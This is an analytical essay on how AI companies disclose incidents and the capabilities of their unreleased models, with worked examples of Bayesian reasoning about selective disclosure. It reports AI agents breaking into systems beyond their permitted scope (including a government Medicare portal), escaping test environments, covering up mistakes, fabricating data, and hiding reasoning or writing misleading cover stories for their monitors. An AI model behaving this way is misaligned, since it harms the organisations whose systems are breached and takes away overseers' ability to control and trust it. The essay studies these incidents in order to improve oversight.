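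At least in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, poor monitoring delayed public disclosure more than secrecy did. OpenAI took at least a week to discover its role in the Hugging Face attack and one day to announce it. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months, but the company told the public within nine days of OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI found the Medicare case in its own review after the same attack. If Hugging Face had been less alert, outsiders might never have heard about that case or Anthropic's.

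### The Medicare email

The Medicare case shows how a delay builds up. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got round blocks on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The portal holds non-sensitive information, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

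OpenAI says it noticed the activity in mid-August, about eight weeks after the event. It told the agency on September 10, nearly four weeks later and 84 days after the event. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the message was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, and that the model had reached four government systems in all. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

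This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A company that sends a government an incomplete report may have to correct it, and investigators often need time to work out what an attacker touched. But Services Australia could have protected its systems with far less information than a full report contains. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said he had met Sam Altman earlier in September and that Altman hadn't mentioned the incident. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it by then.

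The Australian government added to the delay. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, read the email on September 11, alerted the country's cyber security agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts from the period revealed delays and worries in Canberra. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on September 23. He called the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

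The public therefore waited 97 days, and the government was responsible for the last 13. Outsiders would probably have waited longer if Albanese had kept the news to himself, but OpenAI might still have published it eventually. Under a policy the company had announced on September 16, it intended to publish an initial notice of cases affecting third parties "as soon as possible".

### Incidents missing from the table

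Anyone who averages the delays in the table will get too low a figure, because slow disclosures are less likely to have happened yet.

Suppose a developer has two incidents on the first day of every month for a year. One becomes public after one month and the other after ten, so the true average delay is five and a half months. Someone who compiles a table on December 31 will find 11 quick cases but only two slow ones, from January and February. The average delay in that table will be about 2.4 months, less than half the true figure. Incidents that never become public won't appear in the table, however late someone compiles it.

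Some of the slow cases may be the most serious. The post on closed-door research mentions a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while someone was driving. The company knew about the fault for about ten years before it recalled the cars, so a table compiled in the first few years would have omitted it. The company eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths.

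There is some evidence that the known AI incidents are a small part of the total. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) quotes sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, many of them not public. The incidents included models getting round guardrails, escaping from test environments and trying to avoid monitoring.

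That number is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make models misbehave. Mills' sources said that most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. They also said that Anthropic and other companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehavior could produce a large total. At a rate of 1.5%, for example, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 incidents. The total shows that the five cases in the table are a tiny sample, but it doesn't show that thousands of similar break-ins remain undisclosed.

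Some people at OpenAI told Mills that the Hugging Face attack was a one-off caused by unusual testing, and that future disclosures would probably be less severe. Altman also called the attack the most severe incident the company had seen. But he said this while OpenAI was still reviewing its logs, and the company had learned of the Medicare breach only by looking back.

### What the companies volunteered

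Developers also disclose safety problems when nobody forces them to. Anthropic's disclosure of three breaches is the best example, because the victims hadn't noticed them. The company may have feared that the victims would find traces later, particularly once everyone was looking for rogue agents, but it could have taken that risk and said nothing.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including their raw reasoning. Forlini quotes METR calling this "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. According to Axios, Altman has said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment". Outsiders can infer little from this vague phrase except that OpenAI does not consider all of its internal models well behaved.

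On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, along with its new policy on reporting such cases. According to Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026), the models had covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission, among other things. Nine days later, OpenAI added that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unanticipated ways, though it didn't consider any of these interactions a breach.

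The six reports appeared six days after the email to Services Australia and didn't mention the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's policy puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", while the six reports came through faster tracks. The policy has a reasonable purpose, since publishing a victim's weakness before the victim has fixed it could invite more attacks. But it also means that cases without a victim will tend to appear first. A reader who took the six reports as typical of OpenAI's problems in September would have underestimated those problems.

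System cards also contain bad news. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one kind of test. Mills notes that Anthropic designed those tests so that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the model would try to escape during ordinary work. It is still more informative than most incident reports, because Anthropic gave a rate and described the conditions, so readers can compare it with the next model's rate.

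In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, meaning it did things it had no permission to do. A company loses sales when it shelves a product, so the decision is better evidence of real concern than a warning that accompanies a launch. It is weaker evidence of how badly the model behaved, because "not reliably" could describe a model that oversteps once in a thousand tasks or one that oversteps in half of them.

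### Candour, legal caution and publicity

People interpret these disclosures in at least three ways. A company may be trying to be honest, its lawyers may be limiting the damage, or it may be advertising how powerful its models are.

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* gives reason to suspect that publicity is one motive for such disclosures. Within the same two weeks in June 2026, both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially to go public. Disclosing an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents also shows what a model can do.

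But many of the admissions would be poor advertising. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, according to Mills, and customers don't want a supplier whose model makes up data and hides its mistakes. Some of Anthropic's investors apparently also doubted that raising alarm was good for business. Axios, citing The Information, reported that they wanted Dario Amodei to cut back his warnings, although another investor called the warnings credible.

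Legal caution fits OpenAI's handling of the Medicare case better. A cautious lawyer would want to finish the investigation, write to the victim privately and avoid words like "breach". Australia was seeking advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI over Hugging Face. But legal caution can also lead to disclosure, as the long list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus shows.

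Altman gave a more sympathetic account of the delays in a post on X, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. He wrote that OpenAI was balancing its desire for transparency against understanding "petabytes of agent activity logs" and working with affected organizations, and admitted that the company hadn't been as fast as it would have liked. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so he may be right that the work is slow, but OpenAI doesn't have to finish it before sending a victim a short notice.

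Candour is most convincing when a company reveals something damaging that others would have struggled to find out. Anthropic's disclosure of undetected breaches meets that standard, as does OpenAI's admission about its training, which plaintiffs could use against it. OpenAI's July 21 announcement is weaker evidence because the victim was already investigating. A company can be candid about one incident and cautious about the next, so OpenAI's conduct over Hugging Face is only limited evidence of how it would treat a problem that left no trace.

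### What staff told Axios

On November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gave many readers their first account of unreleased models that didn't come from company announcements. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely.

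The sources also said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In internal tests, they said, some models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and feared they would put profit before safety.

Some of the staff thought the problems were fixable and still hoped to make the models safe, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Axios' headline, which called the models "too powerful to ever release", was therefore stronger than the story.

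In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied the central claim. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own detriment. As an example, Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. These replies fit Mills' account better than the view that staff are content and models are well controlled, although companies often avoid confirming or denying what anonymous sources say.

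Worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones, so the number of sources doesn't show how common the worry is. Suppose two companies have 10,000 employees between them. A reporter would have 25 sources if 5% were alarmed and one in 20 of those talked, but also if 50% were alarmed and one in 200 of those talked. Some of Mills' sources didn't work at either company, which makes it even harder to tell how many employees share their view.

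The claims about behaviour depend less on the number of sources. If an internal model wrote a cover story for its monitors, one honest witness is enough to establish it. More witnesses strengthen the claim only if they saw it independently, since many people can repeat the same rumour. To compare internal models with a released model such as Opus 5.5, outsiders would also need to know how often the internal models did this and in what tests.

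The sources had some reason not to exaggerate. Anthropic's shares had begun trading five days earlier, and many of its employees owned some, so they stood to lose money if the story alarmed investors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays that the shares fell below their offer price for the first time that morning, though they had already been falling towards it, so the story may have had little to do with the drop. The sources could also have had reasons to exaggerate. Someone who is losing an internal argument about training a new model may go to the press to win it, and an anonymous source faces no consequences for being wrong.

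Some people expressed their worry under their own names. Mills quotes a public post from September in which Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The AI commentator Andrew Curran said that people he knew at AI companies began to change their attitude in June, though this is only his impression. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted the public to hear from the employees directly.

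Some of the people Mills spoke to thought companies should keep their most advanced models internal and sell products based on them. Outsiders now learn most about a model when it is released, because the developer usually publishes a system card and anyone can then test the model. Keeping models internal might prevent misuse by customers, but it would also remove these sources of information. Staff might become the main source of independent information about the models that mattered most.

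### Confidentiality and whistleblowers

Fear of the consequences can keep staff from supplying such information. Confidentiality agreements protect legitimate secrets, such as training methods, but they can also stop people from describing a danger. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Before the report, outsiders who noticed that few former employees criticized OpenAI could not have known that some had signed away the right to do so.

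Ezell and Bucknall include protection for whistleblowers and limits on confidentiality among seven kinds of policy that could make it harder to hide risks. Whistleblowers are most useful for problems that someone inside has noticed but the company hasn't disclosed. They couldn't have helped with Anthropic's three breaches, for example, because nobody at the company knew about them until late July.

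Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't protect employees in other jobs or conversations with reporters, so an engineer who happened to see a model deceive its monitors and called Axios wouldn't be covered.

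## How far internal models are ahead

The people who spoke to Axios in November said that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than their public ones. They didn't say by what measure, and a company can be far ahead by one measure and barely ahead by another.

### Ahead of whom, and in what units

A company's best internal model can be ahead of the best model its customers can buy. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it conceded that the model fell short of Mythos Preview and published a chart showing the gap. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), the chart also showed Opus 4.7 beating the latest models from OpenAI and Google on several benchmarks.

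The chart is much weaker evidence of how far Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, because it compared an unreleased Anthropic model with models that OpenAI and Google had already released. If two equally good developers each keep a new model for four months before releasing it, each can truthfully claim that its internal model is four months ahead of anything the other has released, though neither is ahead. To measure a lead over rivals, outsiders would have to compare the developers' internal models.

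A gap measured in capability can also be quite different from the same gap measured in time. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Mythos Preview scored roughly 4.5 points above Opus 4.7. Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, so the gap equaled about four months of progress at that pace. But customers waited only two months for Fable 5, a model at the Mythos level.

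When development speeds up, the same lead in months amounts to more points. At 13.6 points a year, a company whose internal models are two months ahead of its products is about 2 points ahead. If it triples its pace and still releases each model after two months, it will be about 7 points ahead, but its release dates would look the same.

### From announcement to release

Dates are easier to collect than capability measurements, and the table gives them for four models. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* gives the release date for o3, and *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card, gives the internal date for Mythos Preview.

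| Model | Earliest known internal date | Announcement | Release | Days from announcement to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 | 0 |
| o3 | Unknown | December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | 117 |
| Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 (early version in internal use) | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (as Fable 5) | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | August 7, 2026 (safety notice) | September 3, 2026 (start of rollout) | 27 |

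The last column is a poor guide to how long only staff have access to a model, because it counts from the announcement. OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on the same day, but by its own account had spent more than six months after training on making it safer. For Mythos Preview, the count is 63 days from the announcement but 105 from the first internal use.

The dates therefore usually give a lower bound on how far internal models are ahead, since a company has to build a model before it can show its results. The bound is weaker for Astra. OpenAI issued its August notice because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking abilities, and it may have kept changing the model afterwards. For o3, the wait for equal performance was longer than 117 days, because the version OpenAI released scored lower than the preview.

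A company can also delay announcing a model. Anthropic acknowledged on March 26 that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released, but only after the accidental leak (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Without the leak, the public would have learned of the model 12 days later.

The four models are also a selected sample. A company has a reason to announce a model early if it wants to explain a delay or impress people before it has a product to sell. Companies rarely make early announcements about models that go on sale as soon as they are ready. The typical wait may therefore be shorter than 117 or 63 days, even though each figure understates the wait for that model.

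Staff also keep developing new models after each release. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and releases each one four months after finishing it. Its best internal model will be one generation ahead of its best product for two of every three months, and two generations ahead for the other month, because staff will have finished another model before the company releases the previous one. If the company announces each model a month before release, outsiders will see only one month of the four-month gap.

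### The most capable model that a company mentions

Outsiders can mistake the best model they have heard of for the best one that exists. Small changes in wording sometimes help them tell the two apart. In its April risk report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview "our latest, most capable model". In the July system card for Opus 5, it compared the new model with Fable 5, which it called its "most capable general-access model". Anthropic staff were already using Model 2 by then, but the public had not heard of it.

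The added qualifier "general-access" was accurate, and a careful reader could have inferred from it that Anthropic had a stronger model that was not for general use. But that reader would probably have thought of Mythos 5, which was publicly known. The phrase gave no one a reason to suspect that Model 2 existed.

### What Anthropic wrote about Model 2

Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Staff used both models for coding, data generation and longer autonomous tasks, according to Axios. The improvement was on tasks "relevant to internal use" (quoted in SiliconANGLE), which may differ from the tasks customers care about.

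Anthropic also gave numbers, but they indicate improvements of different sizes. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which he equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

He suggests that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and left out general skills that would have raised its index score. This would explain both numbers, and it fits Anthropic's description. On the research test, however, the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, 4.5 points more than its successor, so the scores don't simply track how advanced a model is. Model 2's gain is 12.5 points over that successor but only 8 over Mythos Preview.

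Mowshowitz also presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes, because Anthropic compared its improvement with the very large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic wrote that the new jump was not that large, which would also be true of a tiny improvement, so the comparison is weak support for his view. The research test is better support.

Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to a quote in Axios. Researchers call such tests *saturated*. For example, if four of a test's 100 tasks are faulty and can't be solved, the highest possible score is 96. Once a model scores 96, a model twice as capable will get the same score, and the company can truthfully report no improvement on the test. If some of the benchmarks behind an index are close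 to saturation, the index may also understate a new model's lead.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's conclusion about automated research rested substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see. Anthropic's tests had already saturated by February, so it had relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could disagree (at the 95% confidence level). Employees of an AI company may also share an interest in the answer.

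METR learned more than an ordinary reader could, because Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions and gave it a draft of an internal review. But when tests no longer distinguish between models, extra access can't make up for the missing measurement, and someone has to write harder tests.

Anthropic's description of Model 2 also became outdated quickly. It covered the situation on July 15, but Anthropic published it a month later, after releasing Opus 5. The internal version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis in October and November may have been a newer model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a policy that commits Anthropic to a risk report every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by mid-February 2027.

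### OpenAI's perplexity curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of a measurement that doesn't saturate in the same way, the *log-perplexity* of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and lower is better.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of $p_i$, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

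$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. Reversing the logarithm gives $e^{-L}$, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the right token. The table applies this to the published values, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. It includes a Microsoft model that the company later ran on the same test.

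| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences multiply with each token. Over ten tokens, the model at 0.76 assigns the real text about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 does, and over twenty tokens, about a hundred times.

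Pachocki believes that new abilities emerge as this number falls. He wrote that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began after it upgraded to the model at 0.76. But he admitted that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. An outsider who learned in the spring that OpenAI had reached 0.76 would have known the model was better, but could not have predicted the mathematical results.

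The graph shows where an unreleased model stands on the same scale as earlier ones, a comparison companies rarely publish. Mowshowitz reads it as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

### How much the disclosure cost OpenAI

A disclosure that harms the company making it is less likely to be for show. OpenAI described its own disclosure as harmful to itself, writing that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Mowshowitz agrees that the disclosure hurt OpenAI. Competitors learned how fast its models were improving, and they could respond by speeding up.

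Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued instead that if OpenAI was willing to publish its numbers, they can't be very commercially sensitive, so Anthropic should publish too. His argument is at least partly wrong if the disclosure was a great sacrifice. The graph also shows steep acceleration in 2026, which investors would like, and OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public. The company may therefore have gained more by impressing investors than it lost by informing rivals.

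The best reason to trust the series is its length. OpenAI says that it has tracked perplexity for years as its main measure of progress in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. It therefore had less room to choose a measure that flatters its latest results. The series also includes a long unflattering stretch. By Mowshowitz's reading, the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

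OpenAI still chose when to publish. It could have released the same graph in late 2025, when the curve was nearly flat, but waited until the curve had turned sharply downwards. The first graph is therefore a selected result. Later updates would be better evidence if OpenAI published them on a fixed schedule, whatever they showed.

### Objections to perplexity

The flat stretch is also the best argument against using perplexity to measure how far ahead internal models are. OpenAI's products improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, largely because the company trained its models to reason at length before answering. That training comes after pretraining, and OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. Anyone relying on the curve would have thought OpenAI was making no progress when it had o3. A future model could likewise be far more capable than its predecessor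 at the same perplexity.

The test material is OpenAI's own internal code. Pachocki wrote that he chose it because the company relies on it most, and he conceded that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Code is a sensible choice for a company that wants models to do its programming. But OpenAI's models now write much code, and code that resembles earlier models' work may be easier for a new model to predict. This could lower the score without making the model better at anything else. Since the code is secret, outsiders can't check how much of it people wrote.

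The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who relays this, doubts it but calls it possible, and notes that OpenAI had kept only a small amount of text out of training. He also mentions a concern about the *tokenizer*, the software that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could have made the curve look flatter by hiding some improvement.

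Different tokenizers also make it harder to compare companies' models. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens with an average error of 1.0. Both have a total error of 200, so they predicted the file equally well, even though the first has a lower error per token. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead of tokens, which would remove this problem.

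Microsoft's result avoided the problem because its model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and, with OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested it on OpenAI's code. Suleyman placed the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is unusually direct evidence of how far apart two companies are, but it depends on their close partnership, and Suleyman called the access a special case.

A low score doesn't prove accuracy either, an objection PYMNTS attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind. For example, a model that always gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 60% gets every question right and has a log-perplexity of 0.51. A second model gives the right answer 99% on nine questions in ten and 1% on the tenth. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its log-perplexity is 0.47, which is better. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) maps the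 conditions under which an overconfident model scores better or worse. It tracks many saved versions of a model during training on a simple task and finds that choosing by perplexity selects the wrong version mostly when the test data differ from the training data.

Perplexity has a floor, because even a perfect model could not fully predict some text, but nobody knows where that floor is. OpenAI expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger jumps in ability. Two models a hundredth of a point apart might then differ more in ability than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

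### Series and single figures

Anthropic has a shorter series, the R&D Automation Index, which it published in September 2026. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The index is closer than perplexity to what many outsiders worry about, because it describes what models do inside the company. It also depends much more on judgement. Someone has to decide what counts as leading a project, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share can rise because Claude got better or because managers decided to trust it with work it could already do. If Anthropic keeps the definitions and rating method the same, later changes in the share will be more informative than its level.

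A single figure is less informative. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, as Charnock and colleagues mention. Without the same figure for the previous model, readers can't tell how much of the fourfold gain was new, or whether Anthropic would have reported a 1.5-fold gain. A company that publishes the figure for every model has to publish the disappointing ones too, or leave a gap that people will notice.

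Anthropic had not published a perplexity score when Mowshowitz wrote, though OpenAI and Microsoft had. He urged the company to publish one but thought securities law might explain its silence. Anthropic was in the quiet period after its IPO until December 14, and publishing a score might lead investors to ask why such an important number wasn't in the prospectus. Microsoft is also a listed company and published its score, but it had not just gone public. This explanation will be weaker if Anthropic still hasn't published a score in the new year.

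### What reaches only regulators

Laws now require some regular reporting about internal models, but the public sees little of it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and how they decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Developers also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of these risks, but the summaries are confidential, so readers can't learn how a company judged a model like Model 2.

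New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, makes a similar division. Developers' frameworks must address the risk that an internal model bypasses human oversight, and developers must send the state confidential quarterly summaries about internal use.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It requires a developer's model report to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in building, overseeing or testing other models. But this, too, is a report to regulators, so an official at the EU's AI Office may know that a company's unreleased model is writing training data for its successor while the company's customers do not.

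Incident reports have separate deadlines. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. These deadlines can't make developers notice an incident sooner, but they would matter in a case like the Medicare one, if the incident met the legal definition.

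None of these rules requires a company to tell the public how far its best internal model is ahead. Confidential reports can still help outsiders indirectly, because regulators can act on what they learn and can notice if the company misleads the public by giving a different account.

### Reporting on a schedule

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about internal models, in four groups: what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who governs their use. Several of the questions directly concern the gap between internal and public models: how the two relate, how internal models score on a few public tests of research and programming ability, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to them.

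Not all the questions are equally expensive to answer, so Charnock and colleagues name four to start with:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, in broad terms;
- what safeguards the company applies to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training of its most advanced models a human expert reviews, and how.

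Under one proposal, companies would file a new report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The interval matters because a lead can come and go between reports. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model for 63 days before it releases something as good, and each report covers only the models in use on one day. The model would have a 35% chance of appearing in a report if reports were filed every 180 days, and a 70% chance if they were filed every 90 days. Otherwise, it would be reported only if the company itself judged the change in internal use to be significant.

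Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports to a section in each system card. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so the cards can easily leave out an internal model that is never released. Anthropic described Model 2 in a risk report, but might not have described it anywhere under a rule that tied reporting to releases.

Regular reports would take staff time, mostly at the beginning, when the company has to list its internal models. Running difficult tests every quarter is expensive, and the best models have nearly saturated the two tests Charnock and colleagues suggest. Details about computing power could also spur on rivals, so Charnock and colleagues would let companies leave those details out of the public version.

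A duty to publish could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews to reduce this risk. A fixed list of tests would at least let readers see which tests a company had skipped.

A fixed disclosure schedule prevents a company from choosing when to report, but not from understating what its models can do. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could embarrass them later. That is optimistic for models the company never releases. If nobody outside the company ever uses a model, evidence that its score was understated may never emerge.

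The obvious remedy is to give outsiders access, and companies have begun to do so. Charnock and colleagues report that METR has carried out the first assessment of internal risks to cover several companies, using the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could therefore compare the companies' internal models with one another, which outsiders could not do from the companies' announcements. The companies still influence how much of the comparison the public can read. Calvin strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains the company's equivalent of OpenAI's perplexity scores, though he says he has no inside information.

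## How to discount a disclosure

Outsiders who can't see a developer's internal comparisons have to judge its disclosures one at a time. They can estimate how likely the developer would have been to publish the same disclosure if its claim were false, even though they can't recover the results it left out.

### The updating rule

The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. After a disclosure, the new odds are

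$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{disclosure})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{disclosure})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{disclosure}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{disclosure}\mid\text{false})}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the disclosure is if the claim is true than if it is false. Both probabilities have to include the chance that the model produces the result and the chance that the developer then decides to publish it.

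Readers of a disclosure easily forget that someone decided to publish it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. A later essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, calculates what a listener should believe. If the reporter always reports those three flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the listener's belief rises from 50% to 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the belief falls to 6%. A listener who is wrong about how the reporter chooses which flips to mention can therefore be badly misled by true reports.

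### A showpiece from hidden attempts

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that an unreleased model is a real advance. The developer then publishes a showpiece, such as a difficult program that the model wrote. Each attempt at the showpiece has a 30% chance of success if the model is a real advance and a 5% chance if it isn't.

If the developer made one attempt and would have published any success, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.05 = 6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and the belief rises to 1.5/2.5 = 60%.

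Now suppose the developer secretly made 20 attempts and published the best. It needed only one success, so the relevant probability is one minus the chance that all 20 attempts failed:

$$\frac{1-0.70^{20}}{1-0.95^{20}}\approx\frac{0.999}{0.642}\approx 1.56.$$

The odds rise only to 0.25 × 1.56 ≈ 0.39, which is a probability of 0.39/1.39 ≈ 28%. The showpiece is weak evidence because even an unremarkable model had a 64% chance of producing one.

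| Hidden attempts | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 60% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 20 | 1.56 | 28% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 20% |

Readers seldom know the number of attempts, so they have to allow for several possibilities. Suppose one attempt and 20 attempts seem equally likely. Averaging the probabilities inside the ratio gives 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, and a belief of 32%. Averaging the two beliefs, 60% and 28%, would give 44%, which is too high. A developer that made 20 attempts is much more likely to have a showpiece to publish, so the showpiece is itself evidence of many attempts.

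A developer can make its evidence stronger by publishing its failures. If it reports all of ten attempts, of which three succeeded, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.30^3\times 0.70^7}{0.05^3\times 0.95^7}\approx 25,$$

and the belief rises to 86%. Seven visible failures and three successes are far more convincing here than one success with an unknown history.

A poor showpiece can even count against the claim. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* argues that if people normally present their best arguments, a weak one suggests that they have nothing better. In the example, readers who knew that the developer had made 20 attempts and had no success to show should lower their belief from 20% to below 0.1%.

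These figures assume that the developer publishes any success, but a developer with a real advance may want to hide it from rivals. If it would keep quiet half the time, while a developer with an ordinary model would always publish, the ratio for 20 attempts falls to about 0.78. The showpiece then lowers the belief to 16%, because many developers with a real advance would have published nothing.

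### Silence about a safety problem

The same rule applies to silence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that an internal model has a serious safety problem, which is odds of 1. A developer without a problem has nothing to disclose, so it is always silent. If developers disclose such problems 30% of the time, a developer with a problem is silent 70% of the time. The odds become 0.70, and the outsider's estimate falls to 0.70/1.70 ≈ 41%. If developers disclose such problems 90% of the time, the odds become 0.10 and the estimate falls to 0.10/1.10 ≈ 9%.

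Silence is reassuring in this example because developers disclose only bad news. In the theory of unraveling, silence is a bad sign because companies with good news would have published it. Both effects can be included in one estimate. Suppose 30% of developers with a problem disclose it, and 60% of those without one publish a clean test result. Silence is then 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 times as likely from a developer with a problem, which raises the belief that there is a problem from 50% to 64%. An outsider therefore needs to know how often developers publish reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

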